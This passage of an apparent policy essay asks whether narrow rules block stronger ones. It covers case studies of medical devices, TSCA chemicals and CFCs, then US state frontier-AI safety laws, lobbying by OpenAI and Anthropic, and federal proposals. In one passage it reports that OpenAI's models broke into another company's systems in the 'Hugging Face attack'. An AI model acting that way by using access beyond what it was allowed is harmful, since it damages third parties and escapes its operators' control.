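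The industry's support makes sense if a federal rule would replace enough state rules. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on each of ten state rules, or $50 million in total, and a new federal rule would cost it $30 million a year. If the federal rule replaces eight of the state rules, the company's total cost falls to $40 million, so it supports the change. If it replaces only three, the total rises to $65 million and the company opposes it.

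This explanation fits the timing and terms of the deal, but the evidence is circumstantial. The industry also said it wanted to restore public confidence in chemicals, which a company worried about its customers might sincerely want. Whatever the industry's motive, the weak federal law didn't stop states from acting, and their laws seem to have made a stronger federal law easier to pass.

Industry groups still challenged the rules that followed. In 2024, the EPA banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, but gave some companies up to 12 years to stop. *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge* (Rodgers, 2026) reports that the American Chemistry Council and its allies stopped arguing in court that the EPA had overestimated the risk, but kept arguing that the ban went too far at chemical plants. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth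 Circuit dismissed every challenge because no petitioner had shown a harm from the rule that entitled it to sue. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal.

The victory was narrow because the court didn't decide whether the ban was lawful. Unions and public health groups, which thought the rule was too weak, had also sued, and Engelhardt's opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) dismissed their petitions for the same reason.

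Two months earlier, the same court had thrown out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. It was the first appeals court decision on a rule restricting a chemical under the 2016 amendments, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026). The judges held that the EPA had to assess each use separately, take account of evidence that workers wear protective equipment, and seriously consider alternatives to a ban. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) suggests that the ruling could disrupt the EPA's work as much as the 1991 asbestos ruling did. Companies that sell existing chemicals can therefore still win in court, even though Congress strengthened the law.

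Republicans in Congress have tried to loosen the 2016 act. House Republicans released a draft bill in January 2026, and a Senate committee released another in February. The Senate draft focused on new chemicals. According to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*, the EPA would only have to find that a chemical "is not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, instead of finding that it "will not present" one.

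The American Chemistry Council praised the House draft, saying it would help clear a backlog of reviews, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC Backs House Bill Aimed at Reforming TSCA Reviews* (2026). A coalition of health and environmental groups opposed both drafts and warned that they would also weaken states' powers, in the Alliance for Health and Safe Chemicals' *New Proposal in Congress Would Gut Key Provisions* (2026). Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, thought parts of the Senate draft could help the EPA but others could keep it from getting data it needs. She also noted that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year (National Law Review, *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, 2026).

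Large manufacturers want faster reviews so that they can bring out new chemicals quickly, even though strict review protects the old chemicals they also sell from competition. A company that sold only old chemicals should prefer strict review. Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). After the Democrats' victory, National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) said that this Congress might still renew the EPA's fees but would probably not change the law's substance.

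### Gases that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. DuPont was the world's largest producer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

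The first American rules on CFCs covered only spray cans. Consumers were already turning against CFC sprays, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs. Oregon banned the sprays. In 1978, federal agencies banned nearly all aerosol uses of CFCs but did not restrict their use in refrigeration, air conditioning, foam or electronics.

The ban did not clearly favour any American producer. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of it. Their factories could then make more CFCs than customers wanted, which kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans because their governments had rejected the American approach. The rule's narrowness helped American companies by leaving their other markets open, but they would have been better off with no rule.

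In 1980, the EPA proposed extending the restrictions to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped set up a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. It stalled, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

The aerosol ban may have crowded out further regulation, but no one can say how much of the pause that followed was due to it, because other possible causes arose within the same few years. Public interest had faded once CFCs disappeared from spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe think that industry no longer needed a lobby group to discourage further rules. That fits premise 3, the claim that a partial measure reduces demand for a stronger one. But scientists also reduced their estimates of future ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new environmental rules. Greenpeace's account, *Du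 Pont*, puts more weight on the Alliance and its friends in the White House.

In a 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had asked regulators to wait because it thought there was time to settle the science first. It said it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, and that world production of CFCs hadn't been growing.

By then, both assumptions looked wrong. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Production had also started growing again. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began running models with the new production figures, and nearly every scenario led to significant ozone loss. The company's managers accepted their advice that production shouldn't rise further. In September, DuPont publicly supported an international limit, just after the Alliance did.

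The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988, a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6% in winter. Within a week or so, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, said, "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all." In 1990, governments revised the treaty to end production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995.

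Accounts of DuPont's enthusiasm differ. Smith (1998) says DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick agreement and larger cuts than governments had planned. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont preferred a weakened treaty to a stricter American law, and that it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. Both accounts could be accurate for different parts of the period, since DuPont became more opposed to CFCs after March 1988.

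### Profit or science at DuPont

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed sides largely because it expected to make money from substitutes. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skills and capital to make them.

But customers wouldn't pay the higher prices of substitutes while CFCs were available. Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of CFCs a year at 50 cents a pound and keeps 4% of sales as profit, or $2 million. After governments ban CFCs, it sells half as many pounds of a substitute at $3.50 a pound and keeps 15%, or about $26 million. Without the ban, it couldn't sell the substitute, even if it were more inventive or virtuous than its rivals.

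DuPont said it followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but the company had already spent two years preparing to move to substitutes.

Timing is the best evidence for weighing the two explanations. By the late 1970s, the main CFCs were only marginally profitable and DuPont had identified several possible substitutes, although all of them were too toxic or too expensive to sell. Yet DuPont opposed further rules and stopped its research in the early 1980s, so the hope of profit can't explain the change in 1986 on its own. The science can't either, because scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole in 1986, and strong evidence against CFCs arrived only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

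In between, a strict law had become more likely. The ozone hole frightened the public, and both DuPont's lead scientist on the issue and the director of the Alliance thought that severe American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont's old market was likely to shrink anyway, so the company had much less to lose by supporting a treaty, and it had a valuable new market to gain. Most likely, science made regulation hard to avoid, partly through its effect on politics, and the expected profits then made DuPont willing to help shape that regulation. Some people also suspect that expiring patents played a part, but DuPont officials denied this.

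Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on help from DuPont officials, and their account may make the company's decisions look more calculated in hindsight than they were. The profits were far from certain. The electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute, and Congress taxed some of the extra revenue producers would have earned as CFCs became scarce.

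The aerosol ban may even have made the treaty easier to achieve. It lowered the profits DuPont had to defend, and it put American producers at a disadvantage that only an international rule could remove. DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances that European producers wouldn't gain a competitive advantage from it. These effects of the ban are nearly the opposite of premise 1, in which the narrow rule gives firms something worth protecting.

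DuPont behaved more like a favoured firm once it had substitutes to sell. These included HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. The company hoped HCFCs would meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont argued that a ban would slow the move away from CFCs. The argument had merit, because one of the HCFCs it defended had less than 2% of the ozone-destroying potential of a common CFC. Multinational Monitor (1990) still accused the industry of preserving its market by renaming its products. Congress restricted HCFCs in 1990 and set an eventual ban on the most widely used one. In 1991, DuPont accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs.

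### The three cases compared

| | Medical devices | Chemicals | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 510(k), 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Aerosol ban, 1978 |
| Who gained | Most device makers | Makers of existing chemicals | Few firms, mainly European producers |
| Stronger general rule | None so far | 2016 reform, after 40 years | Montreal Protocol, after nine years |
| Part played by those who gained | Opposed replacement | Sued over asbestos and resisted early reform bills | Little |
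| Other causes of delay | FDA's support for 510(k), lack of a ready replacement, real usefulness | Burden of proof, courts, a cautious agency | Weaker scientific estimates, the Reagan administration, public complacency |
| What helped stronger rules | Injuries, for individual products | State laws and probably customers | Ozone hole, threat of American rules, substitutes |

Three hand-picked cases can't establish how often narrow rules block stronger ones. These cases are famous partly because their delays or eventual success were dramatic. Far fewer historians would study a narrow rule that lawmakers quietly replaced after five years. Even if the three rules had been picked at random and one had blocked reform, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of rules that do so would run from about 1% to 91%. All three cases also took place in the United States and involved compulsory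 rules, whereas certification under the AI laws in Connecticut and California is voluntary.

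## What AI developers have lobbied for

AI developers have had little more than a year to show how they treat rules that suit them, compared with decades for device makers and chemical companies. California passed the first state law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, and New York and Illinois soon passed similar ones, so there have been a few chances to see whether companies covered by one law resist the next.

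### What would count as evidence

If premise 2 is right, a developer covered by a narrow rule can be expected to oppose a stricter rule more strongly than it would have before. The most useful evidence is therefore the developer's position before the narrow rule, its position on the next proposal, and how much it spends on lobbying in each case.

A developer's public endorsement of a bill is weak evidence that it wants the law when the bill is certain to pass. Suppose a developer is equally likely to want a law or to dislike it. A developer that wants the law endorses it 90% of the time. One that dislikes it endorses it to get some credit 60% of the time if the bill is certain to pass, but only 10% of the time if the outcome is in doubt. An endorsement then raises the probability that the developer wants the law from 50% to 60% if the bill is certain to pass, and to 90% if the outcome is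 in doubt.

Unlike certification, the state laws are compulsory and don't reward a developer for complying. They can therefore show whether a modest law makes a stronger one less likely, but not how hard firms would fight to keep a liability shield.

### California's law and New York's

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in the last few weeks of negotiation weakened the bill by cutting the fines, narrowing whistleblower protections and removing outside audits.

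Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over it. OpenAI lobbied against it. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary commitment would then have satisfied a state law. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed the bill. Meta called the signed law a positive step, but it and Google have mostly left public comment on these bills to trade groups.

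New York's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required yearly outside audits and banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole act with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reports that legislators won some concessions before she signed the bill in December 2025. But the version amended in March 2026 doesn't require audits or ban unsafe releases, and its maximum fines are 90% lower than the original bill's.

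New York's original text would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights straight away. San Francisco Public Press found that the wording copied from California requires them to report it only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The amended act also uses revenue rather than spending on computation to decide which developers face the heaviest duties, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing would escape them.

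The New York law is the best evidence so far that a narrow AI law can weaken a stronger one. Governor Hochul had a ready-made text from California, another large Democratic state, and companies could argue for consistency instead of weaker rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, says that OpenAI weakened the New York law mainly by pressing Hochul to follow California. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed part of this in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, saying the company had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors. A spokesperson for California Governor Newsom said it was false to suggest that one company had engineered his decisions.

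It's harder to say what Hochul would have done without SB 53, but she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Suppose that without California's law, New York had a 20% chance of keeping the original act, a 30% chance of a weaker one and a 50% chance of a veto, and that with California's law as a model, the chances were 5%, 90% and 5%. SB 53 would then have cut the chance of the strong law from 20% to 5% while raising the chance of having any law from 50% to 95%. These numbers are invented, but something like them seems plausible, and both sides of the argument could then cite New York as an example.

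OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act that Hochul signed, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. The act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said he would return to the provisions he had lost. Some changes may not need a new law, because the amended act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider further reporting requirements. New York also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's.

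### Illinois and its audits

Some companies made the same argument for consistency in Illinois in 2026. SB 315 was based on the California and New York laws but added a yearly outside audit. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained that the audit requirement broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework".

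This time the argument failed, and the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Calvin said he had expected the company to push for a bill without audits and was pleasantly surprised.

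The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed to the bill. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that the bill's audits were impossible because nobody had written standards for them or certified anyone to carry them out. Google and Meta belong to NetChoice, although the testimony said that it didn't necessarily represent members' views.

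NetChoice had a reasonable point about the lack of standards. It is also the best argument for the rival view, because a few years of voluntary certification in Illinois would have made the objection much weaker. But the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, found that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that the audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves time to prepare, and that the requirement should encourage the development of standards. Illinois may therefore have shown that a legislature can create demand for auditors without first running a pilot.

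The audit also checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. A framework that vaguely promised to consider outside advice would be very easy to follow.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
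| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against the bill | Sought alignment with California, supported the signed act | Supported |
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported the signed act | Supported |

A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer subject to the audit requirement. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so victims can't sue under it. Supporting a law like this costs a large developer little, which is a reason to give the endorsements less weight.

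Other states are copying this approach. According to IAPP, Connecticut's SB 5, which is separate from the state's certification pilot, has frontier AI requirements with thresholds similar to those in Illinois. Massachusetts has considered a bill with independent audits.

### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI opposed the first of these laws and later asked for more, but its position didn't shift steadily in one direction.

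In April 2026, a month before it backed the Illinois audits, OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Munis (2026) explains in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe, such as one that killed or seriously injured 100 people, if the developer had published a safety plan and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill had no means of enforcing the plan. This is very similar to what critics of narrow certification fear, which is that developers will get broad legal protection for meeting a light requirement.

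Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. His account is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the main thing the bill offered developers and an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach at the time.

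Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". Large states pass matching laws, which become a national standard in practice that Congress can then adopt. He told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the industry's success with privacy law, where lobbyists obtained near-identical laws in many states. Privacy campaigners saw those laws as gifts to the industry, largely because the laws didn't let people sue. Lehane says that OpenAI is asking for relatively strong rules this time.

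A shared standard like this can act as a ceiling even without a preemption clause. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane listed safety frameworks, incident reports and audits as the essential elements and warned that going beyond them risked "policy creep". He also wanted to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts rather than states. The article offers little support for a state setting a minimum standard for the frameworks themselves.

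But OpenAI went further within weeks. On August 21, it asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813. Lehane admitted that the company hadn't previously endorsed some of them, and wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

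This change has several possible explanations. The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, came to light in July, between the warning about policy creep and the request to California. It probably explains much of the second shift, since OpenAI asked for rules on the kind of incident it had just caused. It can't explain why the company accepted audits in May.

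Cost may be another motive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that has already paid for monitoring may gain if the law makes its competitors pay too, as in Kennard's account of climate lobbying. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argues that the new duties could become a "moat" against smaller companies, though he also thinks the protections may be needed. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would mostly hinder large rivals unless California extended the rules to smaller ones.

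SB 53 began to apply to OpenAI in January 2026, and over the next nine months the company publicly became more willing to accept stricter rules. Whatever the reason, this conflicts with the simplest version of premise 2, though OpenAI's private lobbying may differ.

### Colorado's broad law

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems in employment, housing, credit, insurance and education, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. It addressed discrimination against individuals rather than catastrophes, and it applied to many ordinary businesses. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one.

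AI developers were only part of the coalition that pressed for changes to the 2024 law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and soon promised to help revise it, and technology companies and other businesses wanted it narrowed. Legislators postponed it in a special session in August 2025 after failing to agree on a replacement. That December, President Trump singled it out for criticism in his executive order against state AI laws.

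Colorado isn't an example of crowding out, because no narrow law came first. Companies hadn't had time to build their businesses around the old law, so nobody had a strong reason to defend it. Under Coate and Morris's model, a broad law would probably be most vulnerable at this stage. The case matters to the argument for passing the strong law first, because a strong law can pass and still be lost before it takes effect.

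### Federal proposals

Congress has usually tied the strength of a safety bill to how many state laws it would override. The House draft, the Great American AI Act, paired audits and incident reporting with a three-year block on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A week before Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI called their work "a productive step forward".

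*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The state laws seem to have helped put stronger rules on the federal agenda. The House draft used several of the same elements, and developers that face a growing number of state laws have more reason to want a national one, as chemical companies did before 2016. But Congress could adopt the states' modest requirements as a permanent limit. Trahan's switch to floor preemption would avoid this, and Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also add audit and disclosure rules covering recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors largely without people.

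Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with the Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to test for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

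The original FRONTIER Act relies on private IVOs and lets the government step in only when a danger is imminent. Under Gottheimer's bill, a government agency tests every covered model before release, whether or not anyone has found a problem. Gottheimer thinks outside testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

Gottheimer's bill also builds on a narrower scheme. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing or preclearance. About three months later, Gottheimer announced his bill, which keeps the same basic review period but makes participation mandatory. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he says the aim is to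 deploy AI safely, not to stop it. The voluntary order doesn't appear to have satisfied him, but it may have satisfied others who would otherwise have joined him.

His proposal would test premise 2 better than any of the state laws, because it could delay a profitable release. No major developer appears to have taken a public position on it. OpenAI has said that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that the country needs mandatory rules, but neither statement commits it to accepting a review that can delay a release.

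### Political spending

Most of the known money has come from people trying to prevent or limit state laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), has more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, according to San Francisco Public Press. It spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, when he ran for Congress.

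Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, mostly to support California candidates friendly to the industry and oppose AI legislation it considered burdensome. Politico reports that groups backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. The American Innovators Network spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements in New York and sent voters text messages opposing the RAISE Act.

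Supporters of regulation have also given and raised money. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In October 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with Bores's bill, he co-hosted a fundraiser for her that raised nearly $250,000 with the help of AI experts and software engineers. Technology investors who opposed the bill also helped her raise money.

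Not all of this spending is proof of lock-in, because Leading the Future attacked Bores over a law that hadn't taken effect. Its donors were defending the freedom they already had, and they would have had the same reason to do it if California had never passed SB 53. A company paying to protect SB 53 from a tougher replacement would be better evidence of lock-in, but no such campaign is publicly known.

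OpenAI says it has supported the RAISE Act, but Brockman, its president, has helped fund a campaign against one of the act's authors. He gave the money as an individual, so this doesn't prove that the company's public position is insincere, but a legislator would be sensible to consider both that position and his donations.

### Two accusations of self-interest

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

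The exemption is a strong counterargument to the claim about start-ups. Kudon responds that the threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows, and that "$500 million in revenue is actually not that much money". He may be right that it will cover more companies, but a company of that size can afford to publish a safety framework.

Sacks's accusation is more plausible if the rivals are large. Anthropic had published a safety framework long before SB 53 required one, so the law cost it less than it would have cost a competitor starting from nothing. This gave Anthropic a real advantage, but Google and Meta can easily afford to catch up. Anthropic also opposed SB 3444, which would have given it the same liability shield as OpenAI. A company mainly trying to profit from regulation would probably have wanted that shield.

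OpenAI answers the charge similarly. Lehane wants federal safety rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and argues that a good public framework would reduce the concentration of power.

Supporters of the laws, in turn, accuse companies and investors who resist every rule of protecting their own position. Bores has described his bill as a fight against "corporate power and profits". Without regulation, a developer can keep dangerous incidents private and choose its own safety standards, which may benefit it more than any advantage over a rival. Some of the opponents' arguments also seem poorly matched to the bills. NetChoice warned that the audits in SB 315 would burden start-ups, but the bill required audits only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

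The two accusations could be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times. A bill can also be worth passing even if the companies supporting it expect to profit from it.

### Lock-in, stepping stones or neither

Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab asked whether these laws would become "a springboard toward stronger, more mature forms of AI governance" or the long-term norm. So far, the answer depends on the kind of rule. California and New York dropped audits from their bills, but audits returned in Illinois less than a year later with OpenAI's support. But the ban on unsafe releases that New York dropped hasn't returned in any of the three states' laws, and neither Illinois nor any other government has required auditors to judge whether a safety framework is adequate.

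One would expect this pattern from the combined results of Dana and Nadler's experiments and those of Malhotra and colleagues. It may also have a simpler cause, since a power to stop a release would be the hardest provision to pass under any circumstances.

The favoured-firm route has hardly been tested, because OpenAI's preferred liability shield didn't become law, Connecticut's certificates won't exist before October 2027, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. Until then, a vote on Gottheimer's bill, or on a California bill containing the monitoring rules that OpenAI says it wants, would be the most informative event, because developers would have to lobby on a bill that could block a launch.

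## Conditions that make lock-in likely or avoidable

A certification scheme can crowd out a strong law only if the law could otherwise have passed (premise 5). After the lopsided votes for yearly audits in Illinois, that is easy to believe for audits in a large Democratic state. It is harder to believe for a power to stop releases, since governors vetoed or weakened the strictest bills in California and New York, and harder still for any strong law in Congress, where a bill that President Trump opposed would need two thirds of both chambers.

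Nobody can check these judgements, because they concern laws that didn't pass. Rough probabilities can still show how much depends on them.

### Counting the scheme's own benefit

Suppose a state without a certification scheme has a 20% chance of passing a strong law that would prevent $1 billion of harm, for an expected benefit of $200 million. Adopting a certification scheme might lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 30%. The scheme also prevents some harm itself, unless the strong law passes and replaces it.

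The table shows the average harm prevented with the scheme, for comparison with the $200 million.

| Chance of a strong law with the scheme | Scheme prevents nothing | Scheme prevents $50 million | Scheme prevents $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $145 million | $235 million |
| 30% | $300 million | $335 million | $405 million |

A scheme can therefore halve the chance of a strong law and still be worth having. In the first row, it is worth having if it prevents more than about $111 million of harm, a ninth of what the strong law would prevent. In the second row, even a certificate that prevents no harm is worth adopting because it makes the strong law more likely. The state would be better off without it only if it caused more than $143 million of harm, perhaps by leading hospitals to trust dangerous models.

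Critics therefore have to show both that certification lowers the chance of a strong law and that the scheme does too little good to make up for it. The second point may be fairly easy to show for a voluntary pilot that few developers join, and much harder for compulsory audits.

### Callander's race

The chance of a strong law also changes over time, whether or not a state adopts a certification scheme. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes the regulation of a new technology as a race between policymakers, who are learning what the technology does and which rules would work, and the industry, which is gaining the political power to block regulation.

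Many of AI's effects on society appear only when people use it widely, so policymakers can't simply hold the industry back until laboratory tests show them what to require. The industry has to grow before they can learn about these effects, and growth brings it political power. Callander traces this power to how many votes the industry and its suppliers and customers can deliver, whether those votes are in the places that decide elections, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money the industry has. He points out that the cryptocurrency industry used its huge market value to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

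Some invented numbers show why waiting helps at first and then hurts.

| Year | Chance that lawmakers know what to require | Chance that they could still pass it | Chance of a well-designed strong law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 5 | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| 7 | 90% | 15% | 14% |

A narrow scheme can change both of the middle columns. If certification trained enough testers to raise the first chance in year 3 from 50% to 70%, but also gave developers a stake in the scheme that lowered the second from 70% to 60%, the chance of a good law would rise from 35% to 42%. If the scheme taught lawmakers little, and the two chances were 55% and 50%, the chance of a good law would fall to about 28%.

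Callander's chapter is a short theoretical essay, and he doesn't estimate how fast either side is moving. He treats the industry's power as growing with its market, but public sympathy is one of his four sources of power, and an AI company can lose it quickly. OpenAI was asking California for stricter rules within weeks of the Hugging Face attack becoming public.

He also describes lock-in of the technology itself. The first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies then have a reason to copy that approach, so that such a standard can't be used against them. An early certificate written around today's models could discourage a safer design that doesn't fit its tests.

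Callander's first remedy is to separate market power from political power, for example by giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too strong. The agency could be new, or Congress could choose an existing one early, so that companies can't shop around for the friendliest regulator. In the US Senate, most laws need 60 votes out of 100, which makes it hard for an industry to get an agency's powers repealed. But the same rule would also make it hard for reformers to strengthen a weak agency, and it doesn't protect an agency from the president. Callander wishes Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the financial crisis instead of after it, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told its staff to stop nearly all their work, without any new law.

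The second remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has every source of political power. A government might separate the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message. Companies that disagreed about regulation would then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about the technology. This is in tension with an earlier model by Callander and Hongyi Li, in which more competition makes it harder for a policymaker to learn about harms from the companies. Both could be right, since competitors who want different rules may expose each other's claims, while competitors who all want to sell the same product may prefer to keep quiet. A law breaking up AI companies would also be at least as hard to pass as a strong safety law.

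### Why a first step might help

Reformers in eastern Europe had to choose between changing everything at once and going step by step. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled this choice for a government unsure how its reforms will turn out. They found that gradual reform may be easier to start, and that the best order is one in which each reform creates groups that want the next one.

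The first finding is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a full reform has an even chance of gaining voters $10 billion or losing them $12 billion. They lose $1 billion on average, so they reject it. Now suppose the government can begin with a trial that shows which way the reform will go, and that abandoning a failed trial costs $4 billion. Voters now gain $3 billion on average, so they accept:

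(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 4) = 3

But this argument assumes that voters can still reverse the first step. If certified developers could keep a failed pilot running, voters would lose the protection that made the trial acceptable. Yet gradual reform also has to last long enough to create a group that wants more. In the working-paper version, Dewatripont and Roland add that gradual reform may become harder to reverse because companies invest in response to it. This added durability helps if the reform is working.

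*Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints* (Martinelli and Tommasi, 1997) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, strong interest groups can veto reforms and the government can't commit to later steps, so only far-reaching reforms have any hope of success.

This can happen, for example, when three groups each have a privilege that is worth $10 million to them and costs each of the other groups $6 million. If the government abolishes all three privileges together, each group loses $10 million and gains $12 million, so all of them accept. If it abolishes only the first, the other two groups would each lose $10 million and gain only $6 million from abolishing the remaining two, so they veto further reform. The first group expects this, so it vetoes the first step.

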